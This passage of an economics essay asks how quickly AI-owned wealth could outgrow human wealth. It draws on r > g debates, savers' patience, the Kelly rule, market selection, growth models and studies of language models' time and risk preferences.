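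Kleidon and colleagues remark that people are notoriously bad at grasping exponential growth. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) describes an experiment in which people underestimated it much less when they were given doubling times instead of growth rates. If wealth held or controlled by AI systems grows 3 percentage points a year faster than other wealth, the ratio of AI wealth to other wealth doubles about every 23 years. With a gap of 10 points it doubles about every 7 years, and with a gap of 50 points, about every 17 months.

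Plotting the odds on a logarithmic scale makes early growth easier to see, but it can't show whether the growth will continue. In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain that the early part of an S-shaped curve reveals much about its growth rate but very little about where it will turn or level off. Two curves can even be identical until they approach different ceilings. One of their examples is the geologist M. King Hubbert's 1956 prediction that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, when in fact it continued to rise. Similarly, ten years of data on AI wealth might be enough to estimate the gap in growth rates quite accurately, but not to predict whether wages, taxes or new laws would stop the share at 20% or let it approach 100%.

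The gap can also change suddenly. *The rapid replacement of the Delta variant by Omicron* (Paton, Overton and Ward, 2022) tracked one coronavirus variant displacing another in England, a process with the same mathematics. A single rate could not describe the replacement, because Omicron's advantage roughly halved between 14 and 15 December 2021. If a ten-point gap fell to five points when AI systems owned 1% of all wealth, their share would take 138 years instead of 92 to grow from 0.01% to half.

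Trade between people and AI systems is one reason to expect the gap to narrow. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a similar objection to the idea that one country could come to produce nearly all the world's output, namely that a country's growth doesn't depend only on its own resources. If AI systems found unusually profitable investments, people might be able to buy shares in those investments and earn the same returns. That would remove the difference in returns but not the difference in spending.

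### Which inputs matter most

In the table without transfers, the gap matters more than the starting share. Doubling the gap halves the time to a majority, whatever the starting share. A starting share ten times larger shortens that time by 23 years at a ten-point gap and by fewer than five years at 50 points. A tenfold error in the working figure of $100 million would change a 156-year estimate by 15%, while a twofold error in the gap would change it to 78 or 311 years.

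Once there are regular transfers, the starting share hardly matters. Even at a transfer rate of 0.01%, people would hand over another $100 million in about 15 hours. The date of a majority then depends on the gap and the transfer rate together. Raising the transfer rate from 0.1% to 1% shortens the time to a majority from 46 years to 23 at a ten-point gap, and by more than six centuries with no gap.

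## Does r > g mean that AI owners would win?

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (English edition 2014) made the inequality r > g famous. It means that the yearly return on wealth, r, is higher than the economy's growth rate, g. Piketty argued that this tends to concentrate wealth among those who already have it. But r > g does not by itself increase an owner's share, because returns that the owner spends do not add to their wealth. The gap between r and g matters more for AI systems that own wealth than for families, since an AI system may have little reason to spend.

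### Piketty's two laws

Piketty built his argument on two formulas, which he called fundamental laws of capitalism:

capital share of income = r × (capital ÷ income)

capital ÷ income = saving rate ÷ g

The formula for the capital share is true by definition. If a country's capital is worth four years of national income and earns 5% a year, the owners of that capital receive 20% of national income.

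The formula gives the capital/income ratio that an economy reaches in the long run if people always save the same fraction of their income. Suppose they save 12% and the economy grows by 3% a year. Once capital is worth four years of income, each year's saving adds 3% to it, so capital and income grow at the same pace and the ratio stays at four. If growth halved to 1.5%, the ratio would climb to eight. If r stayed at 5%, capital's share of income would double to 40%. Piketty expected growth to slow in this century and r to fall by much less. Because wealth is more concentrated than wages, a higher capital share would make incomes more unequal.

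Liberty Street Economics (2015), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes the purest case of r > g. An owner earns a riskless return of r, reinvests all of it and gives nothing to heirs. A worker spends her whole wage, which grows at g. The ratio of the owner's wealth to the worker's wage then grows at r − g. With r at 5% and g at 2%, the ratio doubles about every 23 years. If the owner spent 3% of her wealth each year, her wealth would grow no faster than the worker's wage, even though r would still be well above g.

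This case compares wealth with a wage, but the AI share, s, is one group's fraction of all wealth. If all owners earned 5% on their wealth and spent three fifths of that income, their wealth would grow at the same rate and nobody's share would change, however long r stayed above g.

### Saving, depreciation and housing

Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, reject the idea that people would go on saving 12% of their income as growth slowed. Piketty uses net saving, which is saving minus depreciation, the value that existing capital loses through wear and obsolescence. A farmer who replaces two worn-out tractors with two new ones has net saving of zero. If net saving stayed positive in an economy without growth, capital would grow without limit, and replacing what wore out would eventually take all of the economy's output.

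In the textbook growth model, people instead save a fixed fraction of output before depreciation. Krusell and Smith set this fraction at 26% and depreciation at 5%. When growth halves from 3% to 1.5%, net saving falls from about 12% to 7.5% of net income, and the capital/income ratio rises from 3.9 to 5 instead of doubling. At zero growth the ratio would be about 7, whereas Piketty's formula makes it infinite. American data since 1950 fit the textbook model better, because net saving fell as growth slowed and was close to zero in the years before 2014.

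Krusell and Smith also doubt that r would stay high while g fell. People who expect to be richer in the future want a higher return to postpone spending, so r tends to move with g. Under a common assumption about how people value extra spending, r − g equals their rate of impatience at any growth rate. When Krusell and Smith cut growth from about 2.8% a year to zero in a simulated economy, the richest 1% held about 21% of the wealth both before and after.

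An AI owner might have no impatience. Such owners would keep investing at returns that people would refuse, so a world with many of them could have a lower r than a world of human savers.

Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, traced the sources of capital income in the seven largest advanced economies from 1948 to 2010. Capital income from housing rose from roughly 3% of income to 9%, while capital income from the rest of the private sector fell from 23% to 20%. He attributes much of the rise in housing income to scarce land and higher building costs, whereas Piketty described owners gaining by accumulating more and more capital.

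Rognlie also points out that returns after depreciation fall by a much larger percentage than rents as capital accumulates. Suppose a machine worth $100 rents for $15 a year and loses $10 of its value, so its owner earns 5%. If a glut of machines lowers the rent by a fifth, to $12, the owner's return falls by three fifths, to 2%.

The effect is stronger for computer chips. Trammell cites an estimate that the graphics processors used for AI lose 30% of their value each year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5 to 10% for capital in general. An AI system that bought $100 of such chips and rented them out for $40 a year would earn 10% after depreciation. If the rent fell by a quarter, it would earn nothing.

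### Cross-country tests

If r > g were the main force behind inequality, the rich should pull ahead most in the countries and periods where r exceeds g by most. Acemoglu and Robinson (2015), in *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism*, looked for this pattern in up to 28 countries. They compared the income share of the richest 1% with r − g, which they measured in three ways:

- With the same interest rate for every country, so that only growth rates differed, they found no positive relationship in annual data going back to the 1870s.
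- With government bond yields minus inflation, the relationship was negative in annual data: a larger r − g went with a smaller share for the richest.
- With an estimate of what capital adds to each economy's output, after depreciation, the sign changed from test to test, and the overall relationship was never statistically significant.

Comparisons over ten and twenty years gave no clear support for Piketty either. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that a higher r probably increases inequality, but that other forces, above all political institutions, have mattered more.

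The tests are weaker evidence about wealth than about income, since a family can own a growing share of assets while its share of income stays flat. The data also leave out the negative returns that owners suffered in wars and stock market crashes, when r changed most. Acemoglu and Robinson call their evidence tentative and do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

They also show mathematically that modest social mobility can prevent the largest fortunes from pulling away from the rest, even when r − g is very large. This depends on families losing fortunes and newcomers making them, so it might not work against an owner that never retires and never divides its estate.

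### What a fortune loses each year

In *Yes, r > g. So What?* (2015), the economist N. Gregory Mankiw accepts that r exceeds g. He estimates that a rich family spends about 3% of its wealth a year, that division among a growing number of heirs reduces each descendant's wealth by about 2% a year, and that taxes on income and estates take about 2%. For each heir's fortune to outgrow the economy, r would therefore have to exceed g by more than seven percentage points. If the economy grew by 3%, the family would need a return above 10%.

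Piketty (2025), in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, still treats r > g as a powerful source of inequality, but one that strong institutions can overcome. He now emphasises a long movement towards equality since the late eighteenth century. In a footnote he adds that r > g can explain very concentrated wealth only if other factors magnify it, typically because the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor, earn higher returns, or both. He cites his 2014 book for this point, so he does not present it as a change of position.

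An AI owner could differ from people in both respects, most obviously in saving. The table applies Mankiw's calculation to an AI owner that has no heirs and spends only on electricity, computing and repairs. The 5% return and all the figures for the AI owner are assumptions.

| Yearly change, as % of wealth | Rich family | AI owner |
|---|---|---|
| Return | +5 | +5 |
| Spending | −3 | −1 |
| Division among heirs | −2 | 0 |
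| Taxes | −2 | −1 |
| Growth of each owner's wealth | −2 | +3 |

If the economy grew by 3% a year, the AI owner's fortune would keep pace with it, while each heir's would fall behind by five percentage points a year. To keep pace, the AI owner needs r to exceed g by two points, and the family needs a gap of seven. Taxes are lower in the AI column because an owner that never dies leaves no estate to tax, though legislators could change that.

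The comparison exaggerates how much AI owners would gain relative to people as a whole. When a fortune passes to four grandchildren, each gets a quarter, but people still own all of it. Without the line for heirs, the family's total wealth would stay level while the AI owner's grew by 3%. The table also leaves out what many people save from their wages.

Running costs would take a much larger share of wealth from AI systems that own little. If a system needed $5,000 of computing a year to manage its investments, it would spend half of a $10,000 portfolio annually but only 0.005% of a $100 million one. The system might also have to pay for regular upgrades to keep up with rival investors.

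Competition could also reduce an AI owner's returns. Trammell recounts Piketty's finding that American universities with larger endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010, which Piketty attributed to better managers and wider investment opportunities. Trammell expects skill to matter less once AI systems do the investing, because anyone with the same budget could eventually buy equally good advice. An AI owner would then earn no more than a person who hired a similar system.

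The size of a fortune might still matter, because many of the fastest-growing firms are private and accept money only from large investors. According to Trammell's figures, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. This restriction would favour people who already have large fortunes, and would favour AI owners only once they became rich.

### Where the AI share would stop

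Piketty's two formulas together give a simple relationship:

r ÷ g = capital share ÷ saving rate

With the present global capital share of 47% and an assumed saving rate of 20%, r is 2.35 times g. If the economy grew by 3% a year, r would be about 7%. The wealth of an AI owner that saved everything and paid no taxes would then grow by about 7% a year, while total wealth grew by 3%.

A small owner of this kind gains a larger share of the world's wealth exactly when r > g. But at these rates, AI systems starting from the working figure of $100 million would need about 270 years to reach a 1% share.

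Their saving would also gradually reduce their advantage. As AI owners became richer, the average saving rate would rise, capital would grow relative to income, and r would fall. The AI share would stop rising when r had fallen to g. The table repeats the earlier calculation of that limit for other constant capital shares, still assuming that AI owners save everything and earn no wages.

| Capital share of income | AI share if people save 20% of income | AI share if people save 30% |
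|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 0% |
| 47% (today) | 72% | 52% |
| 70% | 89% | 82% |
| 80% | 94% | 89% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The AI share is 0% when r equals g from the start, because even an owner who saves everything then gains nothing. People's saving matters a great deal when the capital share is low, but its effect almost disappears when the capital share is high. Saving 20% of income after depreciation is also high compared with the American data that Krusell and Smith examined. At a saving rate of 10%, the AI share would reach 87% with today's capital share.

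Running costs would reduce the share of wealth that AI owners end up with. If they had to spend 2% of their wealth on them each year in an economy growing by 3%, their share would stop rising once r had fallen to 5%. With today's capital share and people saving 20% of their income, that would happen at an AI share of about 44%, compared with 72% without running costs.

### Whether capital can replace labour

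The capital share would probably change if AI owners accumulated enormous amounts of capital. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe what would happen. It measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when relative prices change. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) gives an example in which wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is 2.

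When capital per worker rises, capital owners as a group receive a larger share of income only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Suppose capital per worker rises by 10%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the rental price of capital falls by about 20% relative to wages, so the owners' share falls. Capital and labour are then called gross complements. If the elasticity is 2, the relative price falls by only about 5%, so the owners' share rises, and capital and labour are called gross substitutes.

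Piketty's argument requires capital and labour to be substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, but the evidence mostly shows that they have been complements. Acemoglu and Robinson list many studies with estimates below 1 and only one recent study with an estimate above it. Rognlie adds that the elasticity must be above 1 after depreciation, which is always lower than the elasticity before depreciation that most researchers estimate.

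*Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell wrote with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in December 2025, agrees with the critics about the past. It cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, published between 1961 and 2017, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that firms are short of it.

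In Trammell's illustration, a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As long as capital depends on labor in this way, accumulation by AI owners would partly correct itself, because it would lower the return on their capital and raise people's wages, and people could save some of the extra pay.

Trammell expects this correction to fail under full automation. A robot that can do any job does not need a worker beside it, so a second million robots can be nearly as useful as the first million. Capital and labour would become gross substitutes, and the share of income going to owners would approach 100%. He concludes that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. The conclusion follows if machines can replace people in everything buyers want. If some important service still required human work, spending on it could rise as everything else became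 cheap, and wages could take a growing share of income.

Full automation would also change what r − g measures. If all income came from capital, the growth rate would equal r multiplied by the average saving rate. Suppose r were 20% and owners saved half of their income on average. The economy would grow by 10%, and r − g would be the other 10%, which is the share of their wealth that owners consume each year. r would therefore exceed g as long as owners consumed anything, regardless of which owners' share of wealth was growing.

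In this economy, the wealth of an AI owner that saved everything would grow by 20% a year, ten percentage points faster than the wealth of people who saved half. Accumulation would no longer lower r, so the gap would last as long as the difference in saving did. At a return of 100%, the same saving rates would produce a gap of 50 points, and AI systems starting with $100 million would reach half of all wealth in 31 years, compared with 156 years at a return of 20%.

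### Albrecht's reply

Albrecht agrees that AI could make capital and labour substitutes, but he argues that the capital share can rise without reaching 100%. In his account, the return that firms will pay falls as capital becomes more plentiful. Savers supply more capital only while the return covers depreciation and rewards them for waiting, so accumulation stops when it no longer does both. The capital share might by then be 70% or 80%, with wages making up the rest.

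Wages could disappear as a share of income in two ways. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, so that nobody was worth hiring for any job, or capital could grow faster than wages forever. Capital can do that only if the return on an additional machine stays above the minimum savers will accept, however much capital there already is. A shortage of land or energy could push the return below that minimum.

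Albrecht thinks fast progress makes this harder, because it makes existing machines obsolete. If chips lose 30% of their value a year and savers want another 3% for waiting, capital must produce at least 33% of its value each year, indefinitely. A perfectly patient AI owner would accept 30%, which reduces the required return by only about a tenth.

The obsolescence argument is weaker than it seems. Chips lose value quickly largely because better ones soon sell for the same price. Owners of old chips lose money, but later investors get more computing per dollar, which helps capital keep growing. AI systems also need power stations and buildings, which last much longer.

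People would have little protection from AI owners even in Albrecht's middle case. The earlier table gives AI owners 89% of wealth at a capital share of 70% if people save a fifth of their income. A capital share of 80% rather than 100% matters to workers because they would still earn something, but it makes little difference to whether AI systems could own a majority of wealth.

### Who the owners would be

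Trammell assumes that people will own the robots. In his essay, even the AI entrepreneurs of the future are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". But he also reasons that the heaviest savers would end up with nearly everything, which would favour AI owners if the law allowed AIs to own wealth. He expects a growing share of income to go to owners who can commit to saving, such as trusts and foundations that spend slowly. An AI-run entity with no human owner could save more than any family trust, and it would have no heirs who could spend its capital.

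A commenter on Trammell's essay makes this objection, expecting the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero because rapid change will create new kinds of assets and AI systems will know much better than people which ones to buy. People could not protect themselves by buying a little of every asset, since many of the new ones would not be in any fund open to them.

That is a plausible account of how AI owners could earn higher returns, but it doesn't explain how they would become owners. When an AI system picks a good investment for a client today, the client keeps the profit. An AI system that owns nothing earns no return, however high r is. A high r will enrich human shareholders unless courts or legislators let AI-run entities own property, or people lose control of the systems that invest for them.

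### The comparison that determines the AI share

Once AI systems have wealth, their share rises if that wealth, including any transfers from people, grows faster than total wealth. This condition reduces to r > g only when AI owners earn the average return, have no earnings from work, spend nothing, pay no taxes and receive no transfers, and when total wealth grows at the same rate as the economy. Over many decades, total wealth often grows about as fast as the economy, so r > g is a reasonable first test for an owner that reinvests almost everything.

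The r > g test can be badly wrong over a few years, because asset prices can rise much faster than output. In 2025, personal wealth grew by 10.8%, so an AI owner whose fortune grew by 8% would have outpaced the world economy but ended the year with a smaller share of the world's wealth.

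## Do owners who never spend end up with everything?

In the simplest economic models, they do. If owners live forever and all earn the same return, the one most willing to wait eventually owns all the capital. But an AI owner that spent nothing, competing with people who spent 4% of their wealth a year, would need about 115 years to go from 1% of all wealth to half. Neither people nor AI systems fully meet the models' assumptions, either.

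### Ramsey's conjecture and Becker's proof

Economists measure impatience with a discount rate. Someone with a discount rate of 4% values a pleasure a year from now about 4% less than the same pleasure today.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it wrong to discount later enjoyments at all and blamed the habit on weak imagination, but he worked out its consequences anyway. On the last two pages, he imagined families that live forever and have different discount rates. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate keeps saving and spends more each year until it reaches "bliss", the point where more income would add nothing to its enjoyment. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate spends its capital and borrows until it can barely stay alive. Society would therefore split into two classes,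 "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Robert Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model*, proved a version of this. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, set out his assumptions:

- A fixed number of households live forever, and one is more patient than all the others.
- They all earn the same return on capital and foresee future prices correctly.
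- Nobody can borrow against future wages.
- The return falls as capital accumulates.

Suppose one household has a discount rate of 1%, the rest have 4%, and capital returns 6% after depreciation. At first everyone saves, and the return falls as capital builds up. Once it drops below 4%, the other households start spending their savings. The patient household keeps saving until the return reaches 1%. By then it owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

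Becker proved that this is the only steady state, but not that an economy would reach it. Mitra and Sorger proved that it would, in finite time, if households adjust their spending continuously. In models where households decide once per period, wealth can keep moving, and impatient households can repeatedly own capital.

The ban on borrowing protects everyone but the most patient. Mitra and Sorger recount a 1982 result by Truman Bewley that in an economy without the ban, these people's spending eventually falls to zero because they have, in effect, already spent their future wages.

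Becker's outcome is worse for people than the 72% limit calculated earlier for AI owners at today's capital share. That calculation assumed that people would keep saving a fifth of their income however low the return fell, whereas Becker's households stop saving when the return is too low to make waiting worthwhile. Real people also save for old age and emergencies, so they would probably keep some assets even at a low return. Bouché and Pakhnin find in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that less patient households can own some of the capital permanently if new households with no wealth keep entering the economy.

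### How much faster patient wealth grows

The effect is easiest to calculate with logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. The discount rate is d.

1. For an owner who spends c dollars a year, the value of spending one more dollar is proportional to 1/c.
2. A good plan leaves nothing to gain by moving a dollar of spending from one year to another. Because a dollar saved grows at r, the value of an extra dollar of spending must fall at the rate r − d. Spending must therefore grow at r − d.
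3. Spending and wealth have to grow at the same rate, since otherwise the owner would either run out of money or pile up wealth that it never used. Wealth therefore also grows at r − d.
4. Wealth earns r, so the owner must be spending a fraction d of it each year.

With a return of 5%, the wealth of people who discount at 4% grows by 1% a year, and the wealth of an AI owner with a discount rate of zero grows by 5%. With a return of 20%, the growth rates are 16% and 20%. The gap is four percentage points in both cases because each growth rate is the return minus the owner's discount rate. A higher return gives an owner more reason to wait, but it also makes the owner richer and so more willing to spend today, and with logarithmic utility these two effects cancel.

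By the odds formula, AI owners would go from 1% of all wealth to half in 115 years with a gap of four points. Starting from today's working figure of $100 million, they would need 389 years to reach half.

This calculation counts the value of future wages as part of people's wealth, so it fits best in an economy where wages have nearly disappeared. A discount rate of exactly zero is also a limiting case, because an owner that always gained by waiting would never spend anything.

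People can lose share without becoming poor. In Becker's economy, the return falls until most people own nothing, but full automation could keep it high. As the economist Takashi Hayashi explains, if the interest rate stays constant, each household's wealth either grows without limit or shrinks towards nothing, depending on its patience. At a constant return of 20%, people with a discount rate of 4% would double their wealth about every four years, even as their share of the total approached zero. They could still be priced out of things whose supply is fixed, such as land.

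### When a patient owner loses

Some owners care more about keeping their spending even over time than logarithmic utility implies. If they expect to be much richer later, they spend more now, however patient they are.

In a case Ramsey worked out that covers such owners, their wealth grows at (r − d)/a, where a measures how much they want to smooth their spending and equals 1 for logarithmic utility. An owner with no impatience and an a of 2 saves half of its income from capital, whatever the return. Owners can therefore value the future as much as the present and still spend a lot. In another of Ramsey's examples, a family that has an income of £500 and does not discount the future should save about £300.

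The table compares people who discount at 4% and have logarithmic utility with two AI owners that do not discount at all.

| Return | People's wealth grows by | AI owner, a = 1 | AI owner, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 8% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| 20% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 96% | 100% | 50% |

The AI owner that wants smooth spending gains on people only while the return is below 8%. At a return of 20%, its wealth grows six percentage points a year more slowly than theirs, even though it is perfectly patient and they are not. If people had an a of 2 and the AI owner an a of 1, a high return would favor the AI owner, whose wealth would grow 12 points a year faster than people's at a return of 20%. The desire to smooth spending could therefore matter more than patience in a fast-growing automated economy. The value of a for future AI owners is unknown. An owner that wanted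 wealth for its own sake would reinvest everything.

### The Kelly rule

So far every owner has earned the same certain return. When returns are uncertain, an owner who saves everything can still go broke.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a gambler can bet on heads at even odds. Under the rule that John Kelly published in 1956, the gambler bets the fraction of their wealth that maximizes its expected growth rate, which here is 20% on each toss. The table shows what happens to $1,000 over 100 tosses if heads comes up 60 times.

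| Share of wealth bet on each toss | Final wealth |
|---|---|
| 10% | $4,500 |
| 20% (Kelly rule) | $7,490 |
| 40% | $783 |
| 100% | $0 |

Betting everything gives the highest average outcome, but only because of a tiny chance of winning a vast fortune with 100 heads in a row. Almost every gambler who does this ends up with nothing. The gambler who bets 40% wins most of the tosses but still loses money, because it takes a 67% gain to recover from a 40% loss.

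Trammell applies this to the distant future. If everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, and some people invest roughly as Kelly recommends, their combined share of wealth will almost certainly approach 100% eventually. He therefore concludes that those who would "inherit the earth" must start out richest, be most patient, follow Kelly's recommendation most closely, and be most able to commit to doing so.

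### Whether markets reward the best forecasters

In a real market the odds are not fixed, because prices depend on what other investors believe. Lawrence Blume and David Easley use the term "market selection hypothesis" for the idea that markets shift wealth towards those who decide best.

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that if investors are equally patient and some forecast correctly, only the correct forecasters survive in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide class of economies with complete markets, where investors can bet for or against any event. In these economies, survival depends only on investors' patience and beliefs.

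The survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) combines patience and accuracy in a single survival index, in which a mistaken belief has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Suppose investors bet once a year on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. An investor who thinks the chance of heads is 50% loses about two percentage points of growth a year relative to one who knows the true chance, and an investor who thinks it is 80% loses 10.5 points. An AI owner with a discount rate of zero that believed the chance was 80% would therefore fall behind a well-informed person with a discount rate of 4% by 6.5 points a year, despite being more patient.

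AI systems may well forecast better than people. If they do, their accuracy would add to their advantage, but only over people who don't use equally good AI advisers.

The best investor can also fail to take over, for several reasons.

**Missing markets.** In an example Blume and Easley construct, an asset doubles savers' money. One trader knows this, while another wrongly believes the money will triple and so saves more. The realist starts with half of their combined wealth and has 2.5% of it by the tenth period. The realist cannot profit from being right because there is no way to bet against the optimist. Blume and Easley also cite an example in which a market with only money and one risky asset drives out a trader who is both patient and correct.

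In a growing economy, how much investors want to smooth their spending affects which of them survive, as it did in the table of AI owners. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) finds that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate.

By the same paper's calculations, when investors differ only in their beliefs, selection works but is "excessively slow". Laws, technologies and the investors may change before it finishes.

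Ramsey thought his most serious omission was the chance that wars and earthquakes would destroy savings. Such disasters take the principal as well as the interest, so the owner who has saved the most has the most to lose.

### Would AI owners be patient?

The theory fits AI systems better than people in several ways. Ramsey showed that someone with a limited life saves less than someone who lives forever, and software need not age. An AI owner has no heirs to divide or squander its fortune, which removes one of the largest drains in Mankiw's calculation for rich families. A family can also make a rule against spending its capital and later have a lawyer undo it. Trammell adds that AI agents may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy.

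Each of these advantages has a limit. AI companies replace their models often, so a fortune would last only if its owner could hand control to a successor with the same plan. A saving rule in software is only as secure as the code, because anyone who can retrain the system can make it spend.

Running costs slow the growth of an owner's wealth in the same way impatience does. If an AI owner had to spend 2% of its wealth each year on computing, its advantage over people who spend 4% would fall from four percentage points to two, and the time its share of wealth takes to grow from 1% to half would double to 230 years.

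Whether an AI system keeps accumulating wealth depends mainly on its goal. A system whose task was to cure malaria would eventually have to spend its money on things like laboratory work and mosquito nets. It might invest first if returns were high, but a deadline would force it to spend soon. A system whose task was to make a fund as large as possible would never have a reason to stop accumulating. A system with a goal it could finish falls between these two, because it would stop accumulating once it had enough, like Ramsey's families at bliss.

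Experiments have not shown that today's language models have a stable attitude to time. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a standard questionnaire that offers a choice between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. The models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. Under the questionnaire's usual formula, which counts the delay in days, the models' answers still imply that $100 now is worth as much as roughly $160 to $260 in a year, and the human answers imply about $575. People who discounted their savings that steeply would never buy shares, so the questionnaire is weak evidence of how either group would manage a fortune.

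The models' patience was also unstable. Reasoning step by step made one small model less patient and a larger one more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models similar choices, and most of them did not respond consistently to the length of the wait and the size of the reward. In an exchange in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model wrote that it had no use for money and had estimated how impatient people usually are. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but imitating people would explain why the answers vary with the wording.

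Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested avoided risk, though to different degrees and inconsistently across prompts. A Kelly investor also avoids some risks, so their finding does not show whether the models would bet too little or too much.

Developers can change these attitudes. Buchanan and Foster used further training to set a model's attitude to risk, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues made a model favour long-term options by altering its internal activity as it ran. A company that trains a system to serve its users can therefore make it spend their money when they ask, but someone could use the same methods to build a system that never spends.

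### Copies that compete with each other

An AI system that owns nothing has to earn its first money, and copying makes this difficult. Suppose a system costs $5,000 a year to run and does work worth $50,000 a year. Whoever can copy it will do so, because each copy earns $45,000 a year after running costs. As copies multiply, competition lowers the price of their work until each copy earns little more than its running costs and has almost nothing left to save.

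The economist Robin Hanson described an economy of this kind in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about software emulations of human brains. In his scenario, the economy grows extremely fast, but most emulations earn close to what it costs to run them. Humans can no longer compete for jobs, but those who own assets get rich as the economy grows.

Competition of this kind would hold back AI owners mainly at the start. They would struggle to keep even the thousandth of the world's labour income considered earlier, unless a system had a skill or a legal right that others could not copy. But competition lowers pay rather than the return on capital, so an AI system that already owned data centres or land would gain from cheap AI labour, just as human owners would. Copying therefore strengthens the case that AI wealth will first come more from people's transfers than from AI wages.

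A rich AI system might also copy itself and divide its fortune among the copies. The division itself would not change the AI share of wealth, but each copy would need computing power, so together they would spend more of the fortune than the original would alone.

### A few patient owners

Selection can favor patient AI systems even if AI systems are not patient on average. Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in June 2026 to two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago and Philip Trammell of the research group Epoch. He said that entities that grow become more common, so a few that care only about growth could end up determining what the whole economy produces.

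Imas agreed that the argument works for anyone who wants to accumulate wealth for its own sake, but he doubted that people usually do. He said that people reach a point where they have enough, and that rich industrialists have often accumulated wealth to win admiration and then built libraries. He did not say the same of AI, and he saw no reason to expect that a fully autonomous AI system with a welfare of its own would prefer dealing with people.

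Trammell replied that some people do seem to want wealth without limit, but that "dissipation shocks," in which their children squander the money or their foundations spend it, have kept them from taking over. He also gave reasons to accumulate that don't require a love of money. Rivals may want wealth to influence politics or religion, where each needs more than the others. A utilitarian might want it to create as many happy beings as possible, a goal that more wealth would always advance.

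Trammell's examples are a more persuasive guide to AI owners than Imas's, because the reasons Imas gives for people to stop are human ones. Selection of this kind can still be slow. If one thousandth of AI wealth belonged to systems that spent nothing and the rest to systems that spent 4% a year, the first group would need 173 years to own half of all AI wealth.

The same selection works among people, so over long periods the AI share depends less on how much the average person spends and more on how much the most patient owners spend. Suppose AI owners start with 1% of all wealth and spend nothing, while people spend 4% of their wealth a year. AI owners then reach half of all wealth in about 115 years. If a tenth of human wealth starts out belonging to people who spend only 1% a year, reaching half takes about 230 years. If that tenth belongs to people who spend nothing, the AI share never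 rises above about 9%. The human share then stays above 90%, but almost all of it ends up with the families that never spent.

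## What do growth models imply for the timetable?

In some growth models, an economy in which machines do most of the work grows by a few per cent a year, and in others it soon doubles every year. Faster growth does not by itself raise the AI share of wealth, because it enriches human and AI owners alike. Leaving aside transfers and wages, the shares change only if the two groups differ in their returns or spending. Suppose people earned the average return, r, AI owners earned a fifth more, and the share of their wealth that people spent each year was 4 percentage points higher than that of AI owners. AI systems that started with 1% of all wealth would then reach half in about 92 years if r were 5%, 46 years if it were 30% and 19 years if it were 100%.

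### When growth depends on the number of researchers

In the growth theories of around 1990, a country with twice as many researchers would grow twice as fast, permanently. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) recounts the economist Charles Jones's 1995 objection that these theories made larger economies grow unrealistically fast. The number of American research scientists and engineers had risen about fivefold since 1950, but growth had not sped up.

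Jones's alternative is called semi-endogenous growth. Its central equation describes how fast the stock of useful ideas grows:

growth rate of ideas = constant × researchers^λ ÷ ideas^β

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, for example by making the same discovery twice. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Growth can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, which gives the long-run formula:

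long-run growth rate = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of the number of researchers

If λ is 1, β is 2 and the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, ideas grow by 1% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, ideas keep growing, but at a rate that falls towards zero.

In the long run the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population, so population growth determines the long-run growth rate. Saving and research spending mainly affect how rich a country becomes, as in the version of the model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026). With the same λ and β, a country that doubled its number of researchers once would grow faster for a while, then return to 1% growth, ending up about 41% more productive than it would otherwise have been.

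The best-known evidence comes from Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who found in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, progress per researcher had halved about every 13 years.

A forum post, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, argues that even if each product gets harder to improve, entrepreneurs can replace it with a new one that is still easy to improve. If the number of products rises with the population, research effort per product need not increase, and growth could continue without a constantly growing number of researchers.

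Either version keeps growth near its historical rate as long as people do the research. World population growth is slowing, so Jones's formula implies that growth would eventually slow too. AI owners' wealth would then compound at returns like today's.

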